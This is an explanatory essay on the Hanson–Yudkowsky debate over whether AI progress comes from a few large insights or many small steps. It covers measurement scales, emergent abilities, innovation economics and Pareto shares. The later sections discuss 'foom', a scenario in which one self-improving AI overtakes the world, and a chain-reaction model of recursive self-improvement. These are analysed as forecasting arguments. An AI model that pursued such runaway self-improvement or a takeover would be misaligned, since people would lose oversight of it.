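# Breakthroughs and small steps in the history of AI: speech recognition, backpropagation and Robin Hanson's view of innovation

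## What counts as a breakthrough, and how progress is measured

Researchers disagree about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from a few large insights, with long stretches of minor work between them, or from many small improvements that few people outside the field hear about. The economist Robin Hanson defends the second view, for AI and for innovation in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, expects a few large insights to matter most. The two argued about this in 2008 on a blog they then shared, and have returned to it since. Their dispute is over what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which the value of innovation is concentrated in a few large advances rather than spread over many small ones.

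The dispute matters to people who try to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of them plot past performance and extend the line. According to a review of such methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the main limitation is that extending a trend assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. That assumption is fairly safe if progress is the sum of many small steps, but if progress depends on rare insights, the trend could stall or jump at any time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. A lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs is among the possible causes of stagnation, and significant algorithmic breakthroughs help drive the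 rapid acceleration.

Some forecasters estimate how many breakthroughs remain. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level across the board. By October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he had cut his estimate of the wait to two or three years. Turning a count like his into a date requires an assumption about how often breakthroughs come. Lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps, also affects who gets there first, since a team that finds one very large insight might move far ahead of every rival.

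### Three senses of the word

A breakthrough is a single advance that accounts for a large share of a field's progress. Progress can refer to ideas, measured performance or practical value, and an advance can be large in one of these and small in another.

An idea can come years before the jump in performance. By 2022 researchers were getting language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, date the steep rise in what the models could do from September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model explicitly trained in this kind of reasoning. One could reasonably argue that the training was the real idea and the earlier technique only a hint of it, but that would date the breakthrough two years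 later and credit different people.

Measured performance can jump without an equal jump in value for money. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on technological progress, found in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that the first nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They may not have advanced explosive power per dollar at all. An early bomb cost about $16,800 to build for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost roughly $10,500, both in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the conventional bomb. Price per ton also leaves out the reason people valued the atomic bomb, which was that one aircraft could destroy a city. People who agree on every fact about the bomb can therefore still disagree about how to measure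 its practical value.

A technique can also be valuable without being new or producing a record score. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", was about a decade old when it became important to the economics of language models. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to refine its V3 model for about $10,000, probably orders of magnitude less than the same work costs on larger models of similar ability. Even if the student does not beat its teacher, distillation could let many more people afford a good model, a gain that would not appear on a chart of the best score to date.

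### Why the choice of scale changes the verdict

Performance itself can be measured in different ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several possible measures for the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, including cotton cleaned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton cleaned per worker per day, and the number of injuries to workers. A new gin could improve greatly on one of these measures but disappoint on another.

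The next choice is the scale, which can greatly change how large each step looks. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 40% of words wrong, and three successive methods each halve the error, to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. Of the total fall of 35 percentage points, the first method accounts for 20, or 57%, and the last for 5, or 14%. Measured in percentage points, the first method looks like a breakthrough and the last like a small refinement, though both halved the error.

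Now count in ratios. The whole improvement is a factor of eight, which is three halvings, and each method supplied one halving. The part of a total improvement that a step supplies on this count is its log share, because logarithms turn multiplied factors into sums:

log share of a step = log(error before ÷ error after) ÷ log(first error ÷ last error)

This gives log 2 ÷ log 8, or one third, for each of the three methods. None of them stands out as a breakthrough on this measure, although the error rates have not changed.

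The order reverses on a third scale, the share of ten-word phrases with no mistakes, which matters if the user needs whole phrases to be right. If word errors are independent, this share rises from 0.6% to 11%, then 35%, then 60%, and the first method contributes least.

| Method | Word error | Share of the gain in percentage points | Log share | Share of the gain in perfect ten-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
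| First | 40% to 20% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Second | 20% to 10% | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Third | 10% to 5% | 14% | 33% | 42% |

Which of these scales is best depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit someone who corrects transcripts by hand, because they care about the number of wrong words. A historian comparing methods from different decades does better with log share, because percentage points favour earlier methods, which had more error to remove. But log share can exaggerate small gains. It counts a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, which hardly any user would notice, as equal to the fall from 40% to 20%.

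Some jumps are so large that how we measure them barely matters. Grace (2015) calculated that the power of explosives per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. When AI Impacts tried other assumptions about the earlier trend, the jump still equalled more than 3,000 years of progress. Few advances in AI are as clear-cut, so claims about them should include a scale.

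### Neural networks and the three inputs to progress

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer on. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, expresses the error as a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces. Deep learning is named for its use of networks with many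 layers.

AI performance can improve through more computation, more data or better algorithms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and training data about 2.5-fold. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Combined with the fivefold growth in computation, this is equivalent to having 10 to 30 times more computation each year. On a log scale, algorithms account for between 30% and 53% of that increase.

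A record score is weak evidence of a new idea, because the developer may have run an old method on more chips. GPT-5, by contrast, probably took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but scored higher on a range of tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, researchers estimate a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

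### Thresholds, where small steps look like one jump

Some measures of progress stay at zero until the whole invention works. A reader who replied to Hanson in 2018 gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. It took many small improvements, none of which alone increased the largest nuclear yield anyone could produce, but together they raised that yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

A nuclear chain reaction has a threshold, which helps explain why the jump was sudden but says little about why it was so large. According to AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the dynamics of the chain reaction explain only a tiny part of the jump, and the rest comes from the gap between the energy in chemical reactions and the energy in nuclear ones. The size of a jump can therefore depend on something other than the threshold that determines its timing.

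*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the term, describes two scenarios in which no single insight is large. In one, each insight makes the system a little better. In the other, most insights change almost nothing until the last missing piece arrives, and then the system improves all at once. So Hanson could be right that individual insights are small, and performance could still jump suddenly.

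As developers built larger language models, certain skills seemed to appear suddenly, and researchers named them emergent abilities. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed many of these jumps to the scoring method in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose that p, a model's chance of getting one token right, rises smoothly as models grow. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the pass rate is about p^L. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, values of p of 50%, 80% and 95% give pass rates of 3%, 33% and 77%. The average number of wrong digits, L × (1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Between the first two models, the pass rate rises tenfold while the number of wrong digits falls by 60%.

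They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. With larger test sets, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, both of which give full marks or none.

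The explanation does not cover everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of exam questions by accuracy and by two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the right answer. On all three, performance rose sharply only once the training loss had dropped below a certain point. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The sample is broad, but a pattern across thousands of models could hide a jump within one family. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) still listed the question as debated.

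Sharp improvements can come from a change in method as well as from the choice of metric. Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A jump can also be real for users even if the underlying ability improves smoothly. A bank, for example, would care about the all-or-nothing score, because a payment fails if one digit of the account number is wrong.

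### What each view has to predict

Either view can fit almost any history unless its defenders commit to predictions in advance. The most direct test is how the total improvement is divided among steps. Both sides accept that advances differ greatly in size, so finding one large advance settles little, and *Lumpiness* includes the complaint that nobody has specified how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. Suppose a field has a hundred improvements of 5% each and one tenfold advance. Anyone would call the tenfold advance a breakthrough, but in log terms it equals 47 of the smaller ones and makes up only 32% of the total. Hanson's side should expect the few largest steps to make up a minority of the total, as here, and Yudkowsky's side should expect them to make up most of it.

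Many small steps should also average out into a steady trend, while rare large ones should cause breaks in it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for such breaks in technologies that seemed likely to contain them, and found ten events that produced large, clear ones. For recent AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into a single scale and found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. The o1 preview came out that month, so even the arrival of reasoning models changed the combined trend only a little.

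However, a steady trend is weaker evidence for small steps than it looks. Ge and colleagues modelled AI capability as a product of several technologies, each of which follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then flat. They proved that if the curves start one after another, the product grows exponentially until the first technology levels off, slows as each of the others does, and goes flat after the last. On a noisy chart, a series of new breakthroughs could look like one smooth exponential. The data also have problems. The audit in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found benchmarks whose scale shifted between versions and tests whose procedures changed, either of which could create or hide a break in a trend.

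The last test is how long a leader stays ahead. If most of the value lies in small steps, rivals will have found many of the same ones, and no single discovery should put a team far ahead. A large insight should keep its owner ahead until others find or copy it. The length of a lead also depends on secrecy, because a team that publishes a large insight gives most of its lead away. A team may also build a long lead without any breakthrough by keeping many small insights secret. A short lead therefore supports Hanson only if the leader tried to keep its methods secret and rivals caught up without copying them.

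## Hanson's argument that most value comes from small steps

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the pair's blog posts from 2008 and several later ones. "Foom" was their term for a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He put it at less than 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

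Hanson's low figure depends heavily on his view of lumpiness. Put as premises and a conclusion, his argument is:

1. In most fields, most of the value of innovation lies in many small advances.
2. AI is not unusual in this respect.
3. Intelligence consists of many tools, each good for some tasks and none good for all of them.
4. So AI will advance through many steps, and many teams will take them.

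Hanson accepts that large advances happen, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he described a record of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. He said the curve is not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He was speaking from memory and gave no figures.

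Hanson's main example in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early on that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do it. If a few key insights were enough, this team should have got far ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart do much better. This is only one case, and the loss of funding makes it an imperfect test. But Hanson also observed that the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and this observation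 does not depend on the funding.

Hanson also argues that a big idea seldom produces a big jump, because it usually depends on complementary innovations, which are worth much more together than separately. The idea's value therefore arrives gradually, over the decades it takes to find the small advances that make it work.

### Oil refining and rayon

To support his first premise, Hanson appeals to the economic literature on innovation, which includes close studies of single industries. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) traces how refiners learned to crack oil, which means splitting the large molecules in heavy, cheap oil into the smaller ones that make petrol. Standard Oil of Indiana began cracking oil commercially in 1913, and refiners had introduced eight more cracking processes by 1950.

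Enos divided technological progress into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase covers later improvement through larger units, advances from other industries, and operators' growing skill. Writing about the 1920s, when refiners mostly improved existing equipment, he judged these later gains to be "as significant as the innovations themselves" by almost any measure except originality.

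This is evidence against crediting the whole gain to the inventors, but it supports less than Hanson claims. Enos describes a roughly equal split, so about half of the gain still came from the new processes. Part of the beta gain also came from building bigger plants, which is arguably not innovation. Enos treats the nine processes as four in economic terms, because several were so alike. If the same even split held for the whole period, each of the four would account for about an eighth of the total gain on average, which is a lot for one step but well short of most of the gain.

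The median time from a new process's invention to its first commercial plant was 11 years, so the alpha phase also left plenty of time for small steps.

Enos's history also shows that a large insight, even with patents, could fail to secure a long lead. Three inventors conceived of continuous cracking in about 1909, a fourth in 1915, and all four ideas led to commercial plants between 1920 and 1922. The invention that looks most like a breakthrough came from Eugene Houdry, a French engineer who spent his own fortune studying catalysts, substances that speed up a chemical reaction. The first commercial plant using his process opened in 1936. A group of oil companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey then set out to develop a process his patents didn't cover, and within about six years it had one, fluid catalytic cracking. Enos roughly estimated that Houdry's process earned the company behind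 it $39 million, while the rival process earned its company more than $300 million. He suggested that the largest firms earn the most because they can apply an innovation most widely, so the gap is weak evidence of which idea was better.

The later history of the rival process raises the harder problem of how to divide credit between a concept and its improvements. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than existing methods when it appeared in 1942. Refiners realised its potential over the next fifty years through a stream of improvements, none as ingenious as the original concept. Suppose the concept alone adds nothing to profits, the improvements are useless without it, and the two together add $100 million. Removing either one would eliminate the whole $100 million, so a historian could defend crediting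 all of it to the concept or all of it to the improvements. When innovations are strongly complementary, the claim that "most of the value" lies in the small ones therefore depends partly on how one chooses to divide the credit.

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used thirty years of detailed cost records from DuPont's rayon plants and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. This is compatible with Hanson's premise but doesn't establish it, since the gain from technical change could have come from a few large changes or from hundreds of small ones.

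### How much the largest inventions are worth

Data on the returns to inventions seem to support Hanson's view less well. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. Returns were highly skewed in every set, with the top 10% accounting for between 48% and 93% of the total. They advised governments to put less weight on the many failures in a research programme and more on its few big successes.

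But the top tenth of a large field could be hundreds of advances, and that is hardly "a few large insights". The dispute turns on how small a group holds most of the value. A standard model for this is the Pareto distribution, a type of power law, which is also how Hanson described the value of tools to AI Impacts. Let m be the value of the smallest advance. The chance that an advance is worth more than x is

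P(value > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly large values become rare, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the average value is finite and equals m × a ÷ (a − 1). To find the share held by the top fraction q of advances, first find the cut-off value t that exactly this fraction exceeds. That gives (m ÷ t)^a = q, so m ÷ t = q^(1/a). Integrating the value of all advances above t and dividing by the total gives (m ÷ t)^(a − 1). Substituting the first result into the second,

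share of the top fraction q = q^(1 − 1/a)

| Exponent a | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Share of the smallest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 21% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 37% |

The row for a = 1.5 shows how Hanson could be right even about a very unequal field. An advance in the top 1% is worth on average about 22 times as much as the average advance, yet 78% of the value lies outside the top 1%. Among a thousand advances, the largest would typically hold about 4% of the total value. At a = 1.1 he would be wrong, because the top 1% would hold about two thirds of the value.

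In a Pareto distribution, the top 1%'s share of the value is the square of the top 10%'s share. Scherer and Harhoff's range of 48% to 93% for the top 10% therefore implies a range of 23% to 86% for the top 1%, which holds a majority whenever the top 10% holds more than about 71%. Other skewed distributions give different figures. For example, if the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, the range for the top 1% is about 14% to 67%. On either model, Hanson's first premise holds at one end of the range and fails at the other, so it is safer as a claim about some fields than as a law about innovation.

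Such data tend to cover inventions that somebody thought worth recording, and probably miss much of the shop-floor improvement that Enos described. Including thousands of these small gains would lower the share of the largest inventions. The data also measure what inventors or their backers earned, which can differ greatly from what an invention was worth to everyone else. A widely copied idea, for example, might earn its inventor very little.

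Skew also affects how smooth progress looks. When values do not vary too wildly, a total's random variation, relative to its size, falls with the square root of the number of advances, so a hundred times as many advances make the total ten times steadier. For a Pareto distribution with a between 1 and 2, it falls more slowly, with the number of advances raised to the power 1 − 1/a. At a = 1.5, a hundred times as many advances make the total less than five times steadier. Scherer and Harhoff similarly concluded that research funders face substantial variability in the outcome even with a large portfolio of projects. Hanson therefore cannot infer a smooth trend just from most value lying outside the top 1% of advances.

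### The citation test

Hanson's second premise is that AI is not unusually lumpy. In a July 2011 post, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted, he based this mainly on AI's record to date. He wrote that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Recent successes owed most to combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He added that older AI researchers usually saw proposed new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. This evidence all predates the rise of deep learning, so it cannot show that AI remained no lumpier than usual afterwards.

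In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test that anyone with citation data could run. He reasoned that bigger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should hold an unusually large share of its citations. He expected that they would not, but said a clear result to the contrary could change his mind.

His confidence came from a finding in a paper that had just appeared in *Science*. Raw citation counts are hard to compare across fields because researchers in some fields cite more than those in others. But when each paper's citations are divided by the average for all papers from the same discipline and year, the distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve.

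The curve is close to lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts roughly follow a bell curve. The width of that bell curve, σ, determines how unequal the citations are. Dividing every count by the same average shifts the bell curve without changing its width, so fields whose curves coincide after the division must have about the same σ. The test should be able to detect a difference in σ, because the top 1% of papers hold about 9% of citations at σ = 1 and about 37% at σ = 2.

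Hanson noted that his own test could fail if researchers cite an advance according to its rank within the field, whatever its absolute size. Suppose the three best advances have values of 3, 2 and 1 in one field and 1,000, 10 and 1 in another. If the best paper always receives 300 citations, the second 100 and the third 30, the two fields will have identical citation records even though the second field is far lumpier. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence before believing it. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

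The *Science* paper's explanation of the common curve suggests another difficulty. In its model, papers that already have many citations are more likely to gain new ones, although each paper's own quality also affects its appeal. If researchers everywhere tend to cite what others have cited, that habit could produce much of the curve, however lumpy the underlying advances are. Hanson partly conceded the point to AI Impacts in 2019, when he said that fields might differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not show.

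In that interview he repeated that citation patterns are the same across fields and gave mathematics as an example, despite its reputation for a few powerful results. He cited no separate count for machine learning, and neither his proposal nor the interview reports that anyone had done one. Finding the usual citation distribution there would only weakly support him, because of the problem with ranks. Finding an unusually unequal distribution would be more informative, because he predicted that this would not happen.

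When Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Hanson replied that one very large advance should change our view of AI's lumpiness about as much as one big earthquake changes our view of earthquakes. He wrote that two in a row would be stronger evidence. The earthquake comparison is reasonable if we already know that the distribution is heavy-tailed, because such a distribution occasionally produces a very large advance. It is less reasonable if the exponent is in dispute, since a very large advance is much more likely at a = 1.1 than at a = 3.

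### Intelligence as a collection of tools

Hanson's third premise is meant to rule out the possibility that intelligence is an exception, even if most technologies improve in small steps, because there might be a few powerful principles behind it that nobody has found yet. He told AI Impacts that most of the value of tools in industry, education and academia lies in the many specific ones, with relatively little in the most general. He expects minds to be built the same way.

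If a tool supplies a share w of a system's ability, and an innovation improves that tool by a fraction p, the whole system improves by w × p. For example, a 50% improvement to a tool that supplies 2% of that ability improves the whole system by 1%. If a system has thousands of tools and none supplies a large share of its ability, even a large improvement to one tool will have a small effect overall.

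Hanson made the same point about cities in 2010, and argued that minds are similar. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there are organised, but nobody expects a theorist to discover a formula for cities and build a vastly better one. Cities work because people got many details right, and those details depend on each other, so improvements have to be gradual.

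Hanson credits culture for what looks like a breakthrough in human brains, the obvious objection to his view. On his reading of the literature, a human without culture is not much more capable than a chimpanzee. He argues that our ancestors got somewhat better at observing others, copying their movements and communicating, until knowledge could accumulate across generations. The change was enormous but did not require a new brain architecture. He told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

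The premise's weak point is that a single method might improve every tool at once, or build new ones. If it improved them all by 50%, the whole system would improve by 50%, however many tools there were. Neural network training is an obvious candidate, because much the same procedure produces systems for speech, images and text. Hanson observes that general tools hold little of the value in industry, but we can't infer from this how valuable a general tool for making tools would be.

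Hanson's favourite example in 2008 was Cyc, a project in which Doug Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that the main obstacle to AI was a lack of mental content, and Hanson thought that if Lenat was right, serious AI projects would want to import what Cyc had collected. Language model developers instead trained their systems on enormous amounts of ordinary text. Hanson was right that a capable system would need to know a great deal, but language models got most of their knowledge through one general procedure, which is closer to the kind of tool he expected to be of minor importance.

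### From many steps to many teams

The three premises alone don't establish that many teams will share in the progress. Hanson supplied part of what is missing in November 2008, when he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry outperforms the rest. One is lumpy design, in which quality varies more because it depends on a few crucial choices. The gap also widens when resources are unequal, when past victories make the next one easier, and when competitors work for a long time before anyone compares results. Leaks of information and shared technical standards narrow the gap by helping rivals catch up.

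A field could advance entirely by small steps and still have a runaway leader, for example if only one firm could afford the computation. Hanson expects leaked information and shared standards to prevent this. He noted that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread their gains much more widely. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

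Small steps can also come quickly. In December 2008 Hanson guessed that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. He found it implausible that this could happen in a week, as he understood Yudkowsky to suggest. If each insight improved the system by 5%, twenty orders of magnitude would take about 940 insights. Yudkowsky thought that two to six orders would carry an AI from its critical point to advanced nanotechnology, which would take between about 95 and 280 insights at the same 5%. The scenario therefore requires a system that can find small insights much faster than everyone else combined, but not necessarily any large insight. Hanson would reply, based on the history of growth, that a single system is unlikely to outpace a world of researchers who share their results.

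### The exception for innovation itself

Hanson considers one kind of innovation, meta-innovation, extremely lumpy. Meta-innovation changes how people (or genes) try new things and spread the ones that work. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he says that nearly all of it came in four events, each of which raised the rate of growth enormously, while ordinary innovation has gone on at a steady rate through most of history.

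| Event | Time to double afterwards | Increase in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | about 30 million years (largest brain size) | from essentially zero |
| Human culture | about 250,000 years (population) | about 120 times |
| Farming | about 1,000 years (population) | about 240 times |
| Industry | about 15 years (economic output) | about 60 times |

The new rate lasted for roughly seven to twenty doublings until the next event. Each transition took less time than a single doubling had taken before it, so Hanson thinks each probably had one final key cause, though that cause may have needed several earlier developments. He attributes all four to better ways of spreading innovations. Reproduction spreads useful genes, and culture lets people copy useful behaviour. He is less sure about the other two, but suggests long-distance trade and travel networks for farming and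 networks of scientific experts for industry.

If the pattern continues, Hanson expects another event within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. This range comes from dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by 60, which gives three months, and by 240, which gives a little over three weeks. But four events are a small sample, and the series combines three different measures: brain size, population and output. Hanson acknowledges that the data for the earliest periods are sparse.

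Hanson's suggestions for the next event include a new kind of language, the direct transfer of brain states and new forms of social organisation, but not AI in general. He also discusses brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains, which he had earlier predicted would speed up growth. He still finds that plausible, but he has some doubt because growth sped up in the previous four events mainly through better ways of spreading innovations, and that would not be the main cause with emulations.

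The same doubt applies to AI that speeds up growth by doing research, since research creates innovations. But AI could also spread them. When one copy of a program learns a skill, its owner can easily give that skill to every other copy, whereas each human apprentice must start from the beginning. By this argument, AI fits Hanson's pattern rather well. But computers have copied information almost perfectly for decades. Hanson lists electronic computing and communication, along with sex, language and writing, among the innovations that did not change the growth rate when they appeared. He thinks they may have been necessary for later jumps but not enough to cause them.

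The distinction between creating and spreading innovations may not be firm enough to support Hanson's argument. A reader of his post pointed out that natural selection does both, because copying genes also introduces the variations that selection works on. People also change techniques when they copy them. If creating and spreading always go together, the fact that AI would create innovations is a poor reason to exclude it.

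In a 2013 post, Hanson granted that AI systems able to redesign their own minds would be a new factor in growth. But he objected that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while only three events had greatly and lastingly increased the growth rate, so any particular new factor is unlikely to cause the next jump. This argument depends on AI being a typical factor, and a technology that could do most of the work of inventing things is much more likely than most to cause a jump.

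Hanson expects rapid change across the world once AI can replace nearly all human workers. Even if this were a fifth event, it would not be the scenario that Yudkowsky described. Hanson says that over the last three events, people shared the gains more and more equally because it became easier to copy whoever was ahead.

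## The argument that a few large insights matter most

Yudkowsky doubts that the gains from advanced AI would spread as widely as the gains from farming and industry eventually did. He thinks one project could find a few insights so general that its system improves at almost everything, and could then pull ahead before anyone copies them. To support this, he cites the difference between humans and other apes, the advantage of general methods over accumulated specialized knowledge, and what might happen once a system can improve itself. Hanson has replied to each argument.

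### Humans and other apes

Humans have landed on the Moon, unlike chimpanzees, although the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about four times as large, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, he reasons, the path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo sapiens* would probably have been much shorter.

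Yudkowsky also argues that improvements to the brain continued to be useful as brains got better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little further use, brains should then shrink, and other organs could use the saved energy. But our ancestors' brains grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more useful. Progress doesn't seem to have slowed much either, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He calls this last comparison incredibly oversimplified.

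If he is right, a fairly short period of evolution produced very large gains in ability, but those gains need not have come from one change. In 2008 he described human evolution as a cascade, in which one easy improvement put another within reach, so a steady process could produce what looks like a sudden jump. The case of the apes is therefore better evidence for steep returns to intelligence than for a single large insight.

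Hanson replies that culture gave humans their advantage. If so, the advantage was a one-time gain, and better brains explain less of it. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas an AI might copy a complete skill to thousands of other AIs.

But he concedes the first 1% of this ability could be worth more than the remaining 99%. On some assumptions, a thousand individuals who pool 1% of their thinking could outdo a hundred million who pool none, while a thousand who pool everything would still lose to a hundred million who pool 1%. Against this, he points to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but seems to have been followed by larger gains than they were. He admits growth records can hardly settle the matter. He expects more thresholds mainly because it would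 be odd if such a young species had already passed all the important ones.

Hanson also had a reply that works even if brain algorithms mattered most. Chimpanzees could not copy the human improvements because genes do not pass between species, but people copy each other's innovations all the time. In his reprinted exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that a human could not just install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson replied that other AIs could use it, and called this the key point that Yudkowsky had yet to argue clearly. The objection is good because an advantage over humans does not guarantee an advantage over rival AIs.

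### General insights and special knowledge

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His example is calculus, which Newton needed for gravity but which also works on a huge number of other problems. He contrasts this with an imaginary species that evolves arithmetic one case at a time. It first evolves the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually the special cases cover nearly every addition problem it meets, so it gains nothing by evolving general addition.

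A team working like this species would need thousands of small discoveries, but a team that understood addition would need far fewer. Yudkowsky expects the field of AI to offer insights like understanding addition, and wrote in 2008 that programmers who have them "may acquire discontinuous advantages" over those who do not.

Hanson agreed that insights differ enormously in scope. In a comment, he guessed that their scope follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones. He granted that broad insights offer a permanent advantage, while a narrow one is useful only as long as its problems still matter. So he and Yudkowsky both expect broad insights to exist and to last. They disagree about how much of the total value these insights hold, and about whether the team that finds one can keep it to itself.

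### How one project could get far ahead

Even a very good insight gives its owner only a limited advantage unless it leads to others. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could use each improvement in its own thinking to find the next. He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes, but it would have levelled off at a k of 0.9994.

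Apply this to an AI. If each improvement makes k further improvements possible, all of equal size, then one initial improvement eventually yields

total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), as long as k is below 1

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so a 10% rise in k multiplies the eventual gain by ten. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky warned that the comparison with a reactor is inexact, because software cannot benefit from the same improvement twice and each new one is a separate discovery.

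If the comparison holds, even a small insight could have enormous effects near the threshold. Yudkowsky lists several ways such growth could start, including a basic breakthrough by researchers, a collection of self-modifying programs that begins to improve without levelling off, and a group that runs existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of computation. Someone could accept all of Hanson's premises about small steps and still worry about the last two.

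Hanson objects here to a high value of k. He observed in 2008 that sets of tools sometimes improve each other, but that these bursts usually run out quickly. In that history, however, people improved the tools, and Yudkowsky stresses that no inventor has ever been able to use the profits from an invention to redesign their own brain.

### AlphaGo Zero

The arguments got a real test case in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and it was the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) presented the program as evidence for his side of the dispute.

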